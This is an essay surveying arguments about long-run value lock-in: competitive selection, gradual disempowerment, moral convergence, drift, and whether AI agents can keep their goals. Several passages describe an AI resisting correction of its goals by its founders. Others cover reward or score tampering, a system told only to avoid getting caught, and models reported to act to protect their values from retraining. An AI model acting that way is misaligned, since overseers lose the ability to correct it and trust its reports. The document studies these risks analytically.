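Competition may be hardest to control in space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there, and send out more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently, that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier.

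The central quantity is G, the average number of new colonies that each colony would establish if every target were still empty:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, C is the amount one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. If G were 2 at the edge of the wave, some colonists could launch their seeds earlier or send them farther. Fewer seeds would survive, but these colonists would still increase in number while pulling ahead of everyone else, and they would become the new edge. This can continue until G falls to 1, when going any faster would mean dying out. At that point, if each colony launches a thousand seeds, on average 999 of them fail. Colonists who use resources for anything that doesn't help them move faster fall behind.

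Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, explains when it would be too late to prevent this race. While the civilisation around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send later, more advanced ships to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth and innovation slow, it can no longer catch them. A strong central government could avoid the race if, before then, it ensured that all colonists had nearly the same personality and kept it. Hanson cautiously estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

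Hanson assumes that even moderately developed colonies need few resources to defend themselves against invading seeds. Colonists in his model still compete to reach empty oases first, so the race doesn't depend on conquest. Easy defence might therefore protect territory that was already settled, but it wouldn't by itself determine who settled the rest.

The amount of selection also depends on the length of each journey. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which allows many generations and therefore a lot of selection. Colonists who crossed huge distances in one trip would go through few generations, though the paper adds that competition might push them towards other strategies. Shulman instead replies that agents with other goals could also expand as fast as possible and pursue those goals later ("Can competition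 between value systems be stopped?").

### Competition among today's institutions

Selection might also change who holds power long before anyone leaves the solar system. Hendrycks thinks it will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever they intend. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will feel pressure to copy it.

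Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. An AI system that a firm willingly buys to replace a worker can count as selfish, which makes his conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming. Buyers and regulators also influence which AI systems spread. If they could reliably detect and punish lawbreaking, lawful systems would spread faster. Hendrycks worries that a system may spread merely by appearing useful, so the outcome depends heavily on how well people can inspect what they buy.

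*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without people. Labour earns around 60 per cent of American national income, and workers spend their wages on things they want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Ideas need people to hold them, so an idea that destroyed the communities that held it would usually disappear with them.

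If AI systems could do all this work better than people, competition would push firms and governments to replace people, and those that refused would lose ground. The economy might then grow quickly while people controlled an ever smaller part of it. In the worst case, people might be unable to afford food or energy. Culture bears most directly on the future of values, because if AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology that is ruinous for humans can survive after its human followers die out.

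*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of language models can disempower people, suggests an intermediate stage in which people may have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams' work is better but reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from those values. This is a conjecture, and the study did not measure it.

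The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who own capital would still earn income from it after wages disappeared, and could have AI systems invest for them. If the systems were aligned, he sees little reason to expect all humans to lose power. A few owners and officials would probably keep it, with honest AI advisers to warn them of danger and help them coordinate. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, competition might lead to the small ruling group that the case for lock-in depends on.

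Ownership may not guarantee control, however. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has hardly any say in how the government spends it. Still, it took a civil war and a revolution, not just gradual change, to remove many of the monarchy's powers. Davidson also gives a stronger version of the argument he criticises, in which about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. People who hand more decisions to AI gain an advantage over others, while humanity as a whole loses influence. The people doing this adopt ideologies that justify it, and objectors control less and less of the economy.

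How easily people could stop this depends partly on how many competitors there are. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms automate more than is good for either workers or owners, because each firm ignores most of the demand it destroys. Suppose an industry has twenty firms. A firm that automates saves 10, but its former workers buy less, which costs the industry 30, or 1.5 per firm. The firm gains 8.5, so it automates regardless of what the others do. If all twenty automate, each saves 10 and loses 30. A single firm that owned the whole industry would bear the full loss, so it would keep its workers. In the model, voluntary agreements to limit layoffs fail because every firm does better by breaking them, and the problem is worst in industries with many firms. The model covers only one sector and one period, so it is weak evidence about values over millennia. But it supports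 Davidson's view that a handful of powers could coordinate more easily than many could, and it shows why agreements may need enforcement.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main driver of history and leave out resistance and conflict. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, perhaps violently, even before the most advanced AI arrives. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of smooth change. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion against it. A country that resisted would also have to compete with others that had accepted the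 change. To prevent an evolutionary future, resistance would have to lead to lasting cooperation between countries, or to some way for a resisting country to ignore its rivals safely.

### Whether to fear competition or its remedy

People who expect competition to shape the future disagree about how bad that would be. Bostrom fears a world where no one has a life worth living. He would consider a singleton to prevent it, although he warns that one could make a permanent, worldwide tyranny more likely. Hanson expects life at the frontier to be as hard as most human lives in history, but he thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

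Hanson is more worried about the central power needed to limit competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he accepts that competition in a stable universe might eventually make one set of values dominant, but he guesses that this would happen much faster if central organisations could regulate competition (see "Whether to prevent, shape or postpone a permanent settlement"). Anyone who shares both Bostrom's fear and Hanson's distrust would need some other escape. Assadi considers three, and two of them don't require a world government, namely strong cooperation between independent powers and a lasting advantage for defenders.

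## The case that reflection or endless change will decide

Even a power that had escaped competition might not decide the far future. If picture C is right, careful thought would lead anyone to the same values, so it would matter little who took control. If picture D is right, the winner's values would disappear in time like everyone else's.

### What convergence would require

Both moral realists and subjectivists can expect convergence. Realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so capable minds might discover them independently, as separate civilisations would discover the same prime numbers. Subjectivists think that what is right depends on what people want, or would want after ideal reflection, and they can expect convergence if people's idealised preferences largely agree. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, says that the two sides can usually translate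 each other's claims. An antirealist can interpret a realist's talk of the correct moral view as referring to the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection.

The two versions differ about who would converge. One holds that there are moral truths any good reasoner can find, in which case aliens and AI systems should find them too. The other holds that agreement depends on a shared human nature, in which case an AI system with a different starting point could reason perfectly and still reach different values. The difference matters a great deal if machines will hold much of the power.

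MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse examine both versions in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. They mean a motivation to do whatever turns out to be good, so a woman who would keep fighting poverty even if she learned that something else mattered more doesn't have it. If such convergence were reliable, even a world dictator would probably bring about an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

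Picture C requires somewhat less: different starting points must lead to the same values, but those values could be mistaken. Doubts about whether people would agree, or would act on what they agreed, therefore count against C, but doubts about whether they would converge on the truth don't.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their moral disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. So humanity might seem to be most of the way to agreement.

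MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while wanting different things in the end. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, though, the first person might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

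Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after a long campaign by the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. With much more reflection, they may end up far apart.

The moral progress of recent centuries is not much better as evidence. People brought up with modern values will naturally think values have improved over time. The spread of liberal values might have been a single trend that could easily have gone another way, or it might have happened because liberal societies did better economically. That advantage might not survive once human labour has no economic value. Much past progress also depended on protest by wronged groups. Chickens can't protest, and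 people could design digital workers who never complained.

All this weakens the evidence that reflection makes people's values converge, but it doesn't show that reflection makes them diverge. Two people whose values have diverged would come to agree again if reflection were leading both toward the same values. Whether there are any such values depends on which account of morality is right.

### Truth without motivation, motivation without agreement

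MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but they see a problem with motivation. The correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange, and it might require them to do things they don't want to do. Philosophers called internalists hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. In that case, people may prefer not to learn what the correct view is. Externalists deny this connection. If they are right, everyone might accept the moral truth without changing how they act, just as many people already believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

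Subjectivism has the opposite problem. What people ought to do is close to what they want, but different people have less reason to reach the same values. Even after correcting their factual mistakes and contradictions, they could still disagree, because ethics has many "free parameters", questions to which a consistent person could give any of a huge number of answers. Two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on which experiences are best, and computers might support a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had. If no objective fact makes one of these better than another, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both people picked the same one.

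People can reflect on their values in different ways. They have to decide how much weight to give their intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. An objectively correct way of reflecting would settle these choices, but subjectivists have little reason to believe one exists.

This argument is strong against the idea that people would come to agree exactly, but weaker against the idea that they would roughly agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse need to rule out only exact agreement, because they think most of the value a future could have lies in a narrow range of outcomes. But if nearly everyone, after enough thought, would abolish torture and care about all conscious beings, and would disagree only about the best form of happiness, it would be fair to say that much of what matters had never depended on early choices.

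Better advice might help people to converge. Bostrom has compared humanity's best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual errors and work through moral arguments that no human could follow. But people would have to want this advice. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to act on it. Even a thoughtful person may not want to obey a wiser version of herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She suspects that, after countless years of reflection, she would no longer think her partner's interests more important than a stranger's, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

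Wealth might also make people more concerned with the good. Another house matters less to someone who already has ten, whereas a donation can go on helping new people, so we might expect the very rich to eventually spend most of their money on others. So far, though, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away only around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that return. Selfish desires may also never run out, since somebody might want more galaxies than a rival has. Patient people save more and so may come to own a growing share of the world, but some of them could be fanatics.

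### How far trade could replace agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. If only some people care about the good, they may still get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a small group wants the greatest possible total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would then consider its future almost as good as if it had ruled alone. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, a group that cares about bliss and one that cares about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

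Trade works less well between groups that both want as much as possible of the same thing. Two religious groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, although either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out a few threats could outweigh much of the gain from trade.

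MacAskill originally thought that the future, if humanity survived, would in expectation be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this estimate to nearly 10 per cent when he first encountered some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent, after studying them more closely.

Trade could therefore achieve much of the good that agreement would. But the future would still depend on early choices, which it wouldn't under convergence. What each group gets from a bargain depends on how much power it has at the time and on what would happen without a deal. If only a few people hold power, most moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. If a majority votes before any bargaining, it might ban things that only a minority values. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also treats the division of the future's resources among different groups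 as a serious possibility. If superintelligent systems enforced the contracts, the original division could last indefinitely. That would be a version of picture E with many value systems instead of one.

### A power that forbids inquiry

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who support E, concede that it isn't impossible that all philosophically ambitious institutions would eventually behave in much the same way, whatever values they began with. Moral realism might have this effect, as might evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should help distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence that they will do the same. In that case, the claim that people could stabilise many different value systems would apply only to institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions. The three authors hope such institutions would be uncommon.

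A world government might be founded on a religious doctrine that wouldn't survive close examination. It could tell its AI systems not to examine the doctrine. If a certain argument made them doubt it, the government could train weaker systems to recognise that argument and keep it away from the stronger ones. It could also stop everyone else from studying the subject, so that people might never hear a true argument against the doctrine. Finnveden and colleagues think that even an incoherent set of values might remain stable this way. The censors might fail to recognise a dangerous argument in an unfamiliar form, but a cautious government could reduce that risk by banning far more than it needed to.

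Refusal might also be quite common, because an agent that wants to protect its present goals has a reason to avoid any inquiry it expects to change them. The more persuasive the moral truth is, the stronger this reason becomes. So if internalists are right that moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, rulers attached to their current aims have more reason to avoid moral philosophy.

Other people might limit reflection on principle. Moorhouse, in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values. People with this view may find a world run by AI successors empty, even if the successors have reflected deeply and done nothing that humans would find offensive. They could welcome a lot of moral debate but still refuse to follow it past a certain point.

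A government that banned useful knowledge might fall behind its competitors, but a government could ban moral philosophy without banning much else, and a dominant institution would have no competitors. So even if every open-minded power would reach the same values, early choices would stop mattering only if the people or systems that gain power allow inquiry and act on its results. It could therefore matter enormously whether an open-minded or a closed-minded power comes first.

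### Immortal things that change

Those who expect endless change doubt that even the closed-minded government could keep its values, because immortality alone doesn't make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations don't have to die of old age, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as animals do, but people keep changing what it does, and it tends to "rot", or stop working properly as the systems around it change.

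One of Hanson's readers objects that firms do age, since founders leave, valuable knowledge gets lost, and successful companies become arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent. This weakens the comparison between firms and an immortal agent, but it only partly helps the case for permanence, because an institution made of AI systems might become bureaucratic too.

Hanson's examples are weaker evidence about institutions designed to resist change. Firms replace their staff and respond to new customers, and their owners can give them a new purpose whenever that is profitable. Much of the change in software is deliberate, and an archived copy of an old program stays exactly as it was. Software rot is a more serious concern. An unaltered program can fail because the conditions it was written for no longer exist, and perfectly preserved values might likewise stop giving usable answers. The plan to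 brief a stored AGI about new circumstances is meant to address this problem ("Can an artificial agent keep its goals while it learns?").

Hanson's recent work on cultural drift gives another reason to expect change. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his argument that human progress comes from natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from one another. The process works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with environmental change and drift within the culture; otherwise, the culture will drift into harmful habits. An interview with him, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, summarises his diagnosis in its subtitle, "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

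A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts Hanson's forecast that fertility will fall long enough for the Amish and Mennonites to dominate within two centuries, partly because these groups may change as they grow. But that reason doesn't support the hope that values will last, since it assumes that even very traditional communities may not keep theirs.

If Hanson is right about drift, the values of a world government could drift further than those of a country surrounded by competitors. Having no rivals would protect it from conquest, but would also remove much of the variety and selection that might correct its mistakes. This applies most clearly to governments made up of people who imitate one another. Hanson allowed in 2018 that AI systems might drift much less if their designers kept the parts that encode values small, stored them in many copies and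 shielded them from changes elsewhere. He still expected their values to drift because of competition and shifts in influence.

### Values that people can edit

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, argues in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that digital technology might make values less stable. He notes that all human cultures share some principles, presumably because human brains are similar and evolve slowly. Programmers can change a computer system's goals and its whole design much faster, so AGI might speed up drift in values unless people worked hard to preserve them. Drift would be especially hard to prevent in a society of many interacting systems, because the society's goals would depend on all of them and nobody could fix those goals in one place.

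People who could edit their own desires might end up with very different values without ever making a change they regretted. Suppose each generation replaces a random 1 per cent of its values and fully approves of the replacements. After 500 generations, less than 1 per cent of the original values would remain. AI systems that faithfully served people's current wishes wouldn't stop this, because the systems' goals would change with every edit. An earlier generation might be horrified by the result, but by then nobody would share its standards.

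Tomasik thinks people should expect this sort of change by default. He imagines a small mammal, fifty million years ago, that notices its ancestors' tails getting longer and concludes that the trend will continue forever. Humans who expect their growing compassion to last may be making the same mistake. He also thinks it would be very surprising if, after billions of years of life on Earth, the values that survived were those of humans in this century. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the claim that they will, but no previous species was close to building minds whose goals it could choose and copy exactly.

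### States that cannot be left

A general reply to the idea that change will go on forever is that values can get stuck. Tomasik compares a civilisation's values to a golf ball that rolls around a course at random. If it falls into a hole, it stays there until something knocks it out. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar point about societies. He argues that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent.

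If a civilisation has a chance p of entering a permanent state each year, the chance that it is still changing after n years is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 37 per cent after 10,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 100,000 years. Even a very small annual chance therefore makes a permanent state almost certain over the periods for which life might last.

The calculation depends on p, the chance of lock-in per century, not shrinking too quickly. If that chance were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the civilisation would have about a 98 per cent chance of never locking in its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if states that now seem fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, something must already have stabilised. Karnofsky describes one way this could happen, in which a world of "true dynamism" has measures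 to prevent lock-in and enforce some diversity, perhaps even some randomness. For values to keep changing forever in such a world, those measures would have to be permanent.

Endless change will fix a civilisation's values only if it eventually leads to a permanent state. Mathematicians have shown that a point moving at random on an endless flat grid will eventually reach every place on it, but on a three-dimensional grid it has only about a one in three chance of ever returning to where it started. Values can vary in far more than three ways, so a civilisation might keep changing forever if permanent states were rare. They may not be rare, however. If people could preserve almost any set of values once they decided to, a civilisation would almost always be close to a permanent state.

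The most disputed assumption is that some states can't be left. Suppose that a changing civilisation has an annual chance p of settling on one set of values, and that a settled one has an annual chance q of starting to change again. In the long run, it will spend a fraction p / (p + q) of its time settled. If p is one in a thousand and q is one in a million, that fraction is 99.9 per cent, and each settled period lasts a million years on average. But the civilisation would still go through one set of values after another, and the first would not govern the rest of history. Anyone who agrees with Hanson that something will always disturb a settled order can accept the mathematics but deny that q is ever zero.

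Even if q is zero, the argument doesn't determine which permanent state a civilisation will reach, and extinction is one possibility. Tomasik suspects that values may drift so much before any lock-in that the final ones would seem almost completely alien to people today. Picture D would then be false, since change would eventually stop, but present choices might have hardly any predictable effect on where it stopped. Early choices matter only if values settle fairly soon or if something people do now affects which permanent states remain possible. Karnofsky notes that digital people might live much faster than biological ones, so the rest of this century could contain a great deal of history. That would bring lock-in closer in calendar time but also give values more opportunity to drift beforehand.

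## Can an artificial agent keep its goals while it learns?

Stopping values from drifting would require agents whose goals stayed the same while their knowledge changed. There is a well-known argument that intelligent machines would want to keep their goals, but whether they could is a separate and harder question.

### Why an agent would want to keep its goals

Suppose an agent values only A, and somebody offers to rewrite it so that it values only B. If it refuses, it expects to bring about 100 units of A. If it accepts, its later self will work for B and produce perhaps 5 units of A as a by-product. The later self might produce thousands of units of B and be satisfied, but the agent decides by its current values, so it compares 100 with 5 and refuses. If the change were otherwise certain, the agent would give up anything less than 95 units of A to prevent it.

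Omohundro argued along these lines in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the tendency goal-content integrity. The tendency applies only to final goals, since an agent that wants A will readily stop building one kind of factory when it learns that another kind makes more A. Bostrom thinks keeping its final goals may matter even more to a software agent than survival. Such an agent can copy itself or move to new hardware, so no particular copy needs to survive if something else keeps working toward A.

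Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. Suppose an agent expects to get 100 units of A, and a trading partner who can inspect its goals offers 40 more, but only if it values promise-keeping for its own sake. If keeping its promises would lose it 10 units, the agent can expect 130 by adopting the new goal, so the change serves its present goal. An agent may also change its goals because others care what it wants and treat it better or worse accordingly, or because it has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Goals also take up memory, so an agent has a reason to delete any part of them that is unlikely ever to be worth the storage.

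The trading case wouldn't necessarily make the agent less stable afterwards, because it would want to protect the promise-keeping too. Deletion seems more worrying for a long constitution. If nobody had tried to own a person for 100,000 years, an agent trying to save storage space might judge that the ban on owning people was no longer worth keeping. The founders could probably prevent this by making the agent value the whole text for its own sake, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

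People are the only generally intelligent agents that we know of, and they often don't guard their values in this way, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee goal-content integrity. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake. She may have wanted all along to become that sort of person, or she may not know exactly what her final values are.

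### When the argument fails

The agent refused the offer because it used its present goal to judge a future in which it would have a different one. A designer might build an agent that judges differently, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what would happen. In its model, an agent can replace its utility function, or its rule for choosing actions, at every step. One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

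Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose it can earn at most 1 per step, and each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent expects 0.6 per step while it is trying to win. A version of it that no longer cared about winning would earn 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command |
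|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its changed self will play | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its false score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may change itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because it foresees that changing it would bring one more step at 0.6 and then nothing better than 0.1.

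Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues its original goal, foresees the effects of its actions and starts out choosing optimally, it will make only changes to itself that are harmless by that goal, however many chances it gets. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The newer proof doesn't need that condition, so it also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. Everitt and colleagues admit that part of their result is nearly a tautology, since an agent that pursues its original goal with foresight will naturally do well by that goal. Still, designers can learn from it that goal-content integrity depends on both the pursuit of the original goal and the foresight. The result is also a warning about reinforcement learning, the method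 of training AI systems by reward, because an agent that tries to maximise whatever score it will have at each moment has a reason to tamper with the score.

A stable utility function may not be enough, even when the agent is realistic. The chess player could keep its goal and still tamper with the program that reports who has won. Similarly, a police force whose goal was to have no *reported* breaches of the constitution could keep that goal for a million years while people broke the constitution every day.

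Realistic agents are also hard to correct. If the founders got the original goal wrong, the agent would resist their attempts to fix it. If they gave it a rough goal and meant it to learn a better one from people, it might prefer to stop learning and keep the rough one. So founders who wanted an institution that could improve its values could accidentally make the rough goal permanent.

All this concerns changes that an agent makes deliberately. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and say that future work should relax this assumption. In tests, some current language models have acted as if to protect their values from retraining, but an agent that wants to keep its goals can still lose them.

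### Goals stated in outdated concepts

An agent can lose a goal by learning that the world doesn't contain the things the goal was about. An agent usually has to state its goal in terms of its model of the world, or ontology. If it replaces the model, its old goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, so it has to translate its goal before it can plan anything.

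De Blanc tested a translation method on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searches for the translation between the two models that comes closest to making each a working copy of the other. If the agent translates a state from the five-square model into the four-square model, predicts the effect of a move there and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the five-square model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. The program measures the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

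In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one. The new second square matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the middle square matched the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

But the result could have been worse if the agent had originally wanted to stand in the second square from the left. In the new corridor, the second square would then be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent would put about half as much value on a square that nobody had thought about when they set its goal. The program also found several different solutions, depending on where its search started, so the agent's new goal could depend partly on luck. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models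 of a certain kind, with fixed senses and actions, and it would take too much computing for large ones.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't go out of date when its theories do. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and inputs are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. Such an agent would be like the police force that only wants good reports.

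Many ontological crises would probably be harmless. Physicists learned quantum mechanics without changing their minds about what a warm room is. The dangerous cases seem to be those in which the features that a concept combines stop occurring together. "Person" now refers to beings that have human bodies, can reason and can suffer. If engineers built minds with only some of these features, an agent that enforced a ban on owning persons would have to decide which features mattered. The agent's desire to keep its goal (goal-content integrity) wouldn't help it decide, because it could sincerely regard any of several translations of the goal as preserving it.

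### Trust in a successor

An agent that builds a better version of itself can't predict everything its successor will do, because a successor whose every decision it could predict would hardly be an improvement. It therefore needs more general reasons to trust the successor.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* is a web post introducing a 2013 paper on this problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They call an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version is an agent that acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and that wants a successor with the same rule. To approve this successor, the agent has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to trust its own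 proofs. But Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, says that if a system can prove "if X is provable here, then X is true", it can already prove X. A system that could prove this about every X could therefore prove every X, including the false ones. A consistent agent could fully trust only a successor with weaker axioms, which could in turn fully trust only a successor with even weaker axioms.

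Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle in some cases. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power, which would include any real agent.

Engineers usually rely on tests, but Yudkowsky asks for proofs because a small risk adds up if it occurs afresh with every modification. If each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million modifications and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five million. No practical amount of testing would reveal risks much smaller than one in a million. A proof also has a risk, because its axioms may be false, but the agent takes that risk only once, not with every modification.

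A critic commenting on the post doubted that this research would be relevant. He suggested that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of advanced AI, and that one built on formal logic was unlikely to be the right one. Yudkowsky agreed that real systems would look very different. But he compared the problem to chess, where someone who couldn't say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a practical chess program. The critic may well be right that advanced AI won't be built on formal logic, but repeated risks accumulate in any design.

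Later work considers agents that use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results. It first considers an agent that decides all at once what it will do in every possible situation. If the agent's rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this is hardly trust, because the agent has already made all of its later self's decisions.

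A more realistic agent decides case by case, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, red is the better bet, so it may end up with only $5. Its goal never changes, but it would still have a reason to rewrite how it makes decisions. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent was free of such problems. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to look for weaker ones.

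A dominant institution could avoid much of this difficulty by never building anything smarter than its first AGI, since human-level systems might be enough to keep it in power. Some of the difficulty would remain, though, because, as another reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked, any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. A learning agent's future self is also a successor, and the agent can't foresee everything that successor will conclude.

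### Values mixed with everything else

How much learning threatens an agent's goals depends on where those goals are stored. If they were in a separate file that learning never changed, the founders could store many copies of it with error correction ("How long could a fixed set of values last?"), and new facts would change only how the agent pursued its goals. Hanson's concession that AI systems might drift much less than people do depends on designers being able to separate values in this way.

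It is not clear that an artificial agent could keep its goals while it learns. In the Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that humans, the only general intelligence we know of, seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Today's language models don't store their values separately either, since training adjusts the same weights for both knowledge and behaviour. If AGI is similar, learning anything might shift its values slightly. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it ensures that a computer processes its data correctly, and the shift would come from processing new data correctly.

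Keeping values in a separate file would not be completely safe either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed an AI with fixed thinking and decision procedures, which had its main goal built in, and a database of beliefs that it could update. He himself noted that the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs, and that those can change. An AI could therefore undergo an ontological crisis even if its values were perfectly separate from its beliefs.

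There is good reason, though, to expect AI systems' goals to drift less than people's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that human values change with hunger, age and company partly because this helped our ancestors to reproduce. Evolution gave people rough substitutes for reproductive success, and the best substitute varied with circumstances. It is much less clear why training would favour changeable goals in a system that directly pursued what its trainers rewarded. If developers understood how training forms an AI system's goals, they could also remove such causes of change. But this isn't much of a reason to expect no drift at all over a million years.

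### How an institution could limit drift

Because of this uncertainty, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose ways for an institution to preserve its original values even if some of its members drift, so that it doesn't depend on any single AI system keeping its goals.

The simplest way to keep AI systems' goals from changing is to reset the systems. One that processes tax returns could start every morning from the same well-tested state, so that nothing it learned the day before could affect it. ("Whether to prevent, shape or postpone a permanent settlement" discusses whether it is wrong to do this to a mind that may be conscious.) AI systems that work as scientists and engineers would need longer memories. The institution could look for the smallest change that gave a trusted system the necessary skill, then test the result. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would then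 have to approve every new design. These supervisors might not always know whether a design was the best one, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

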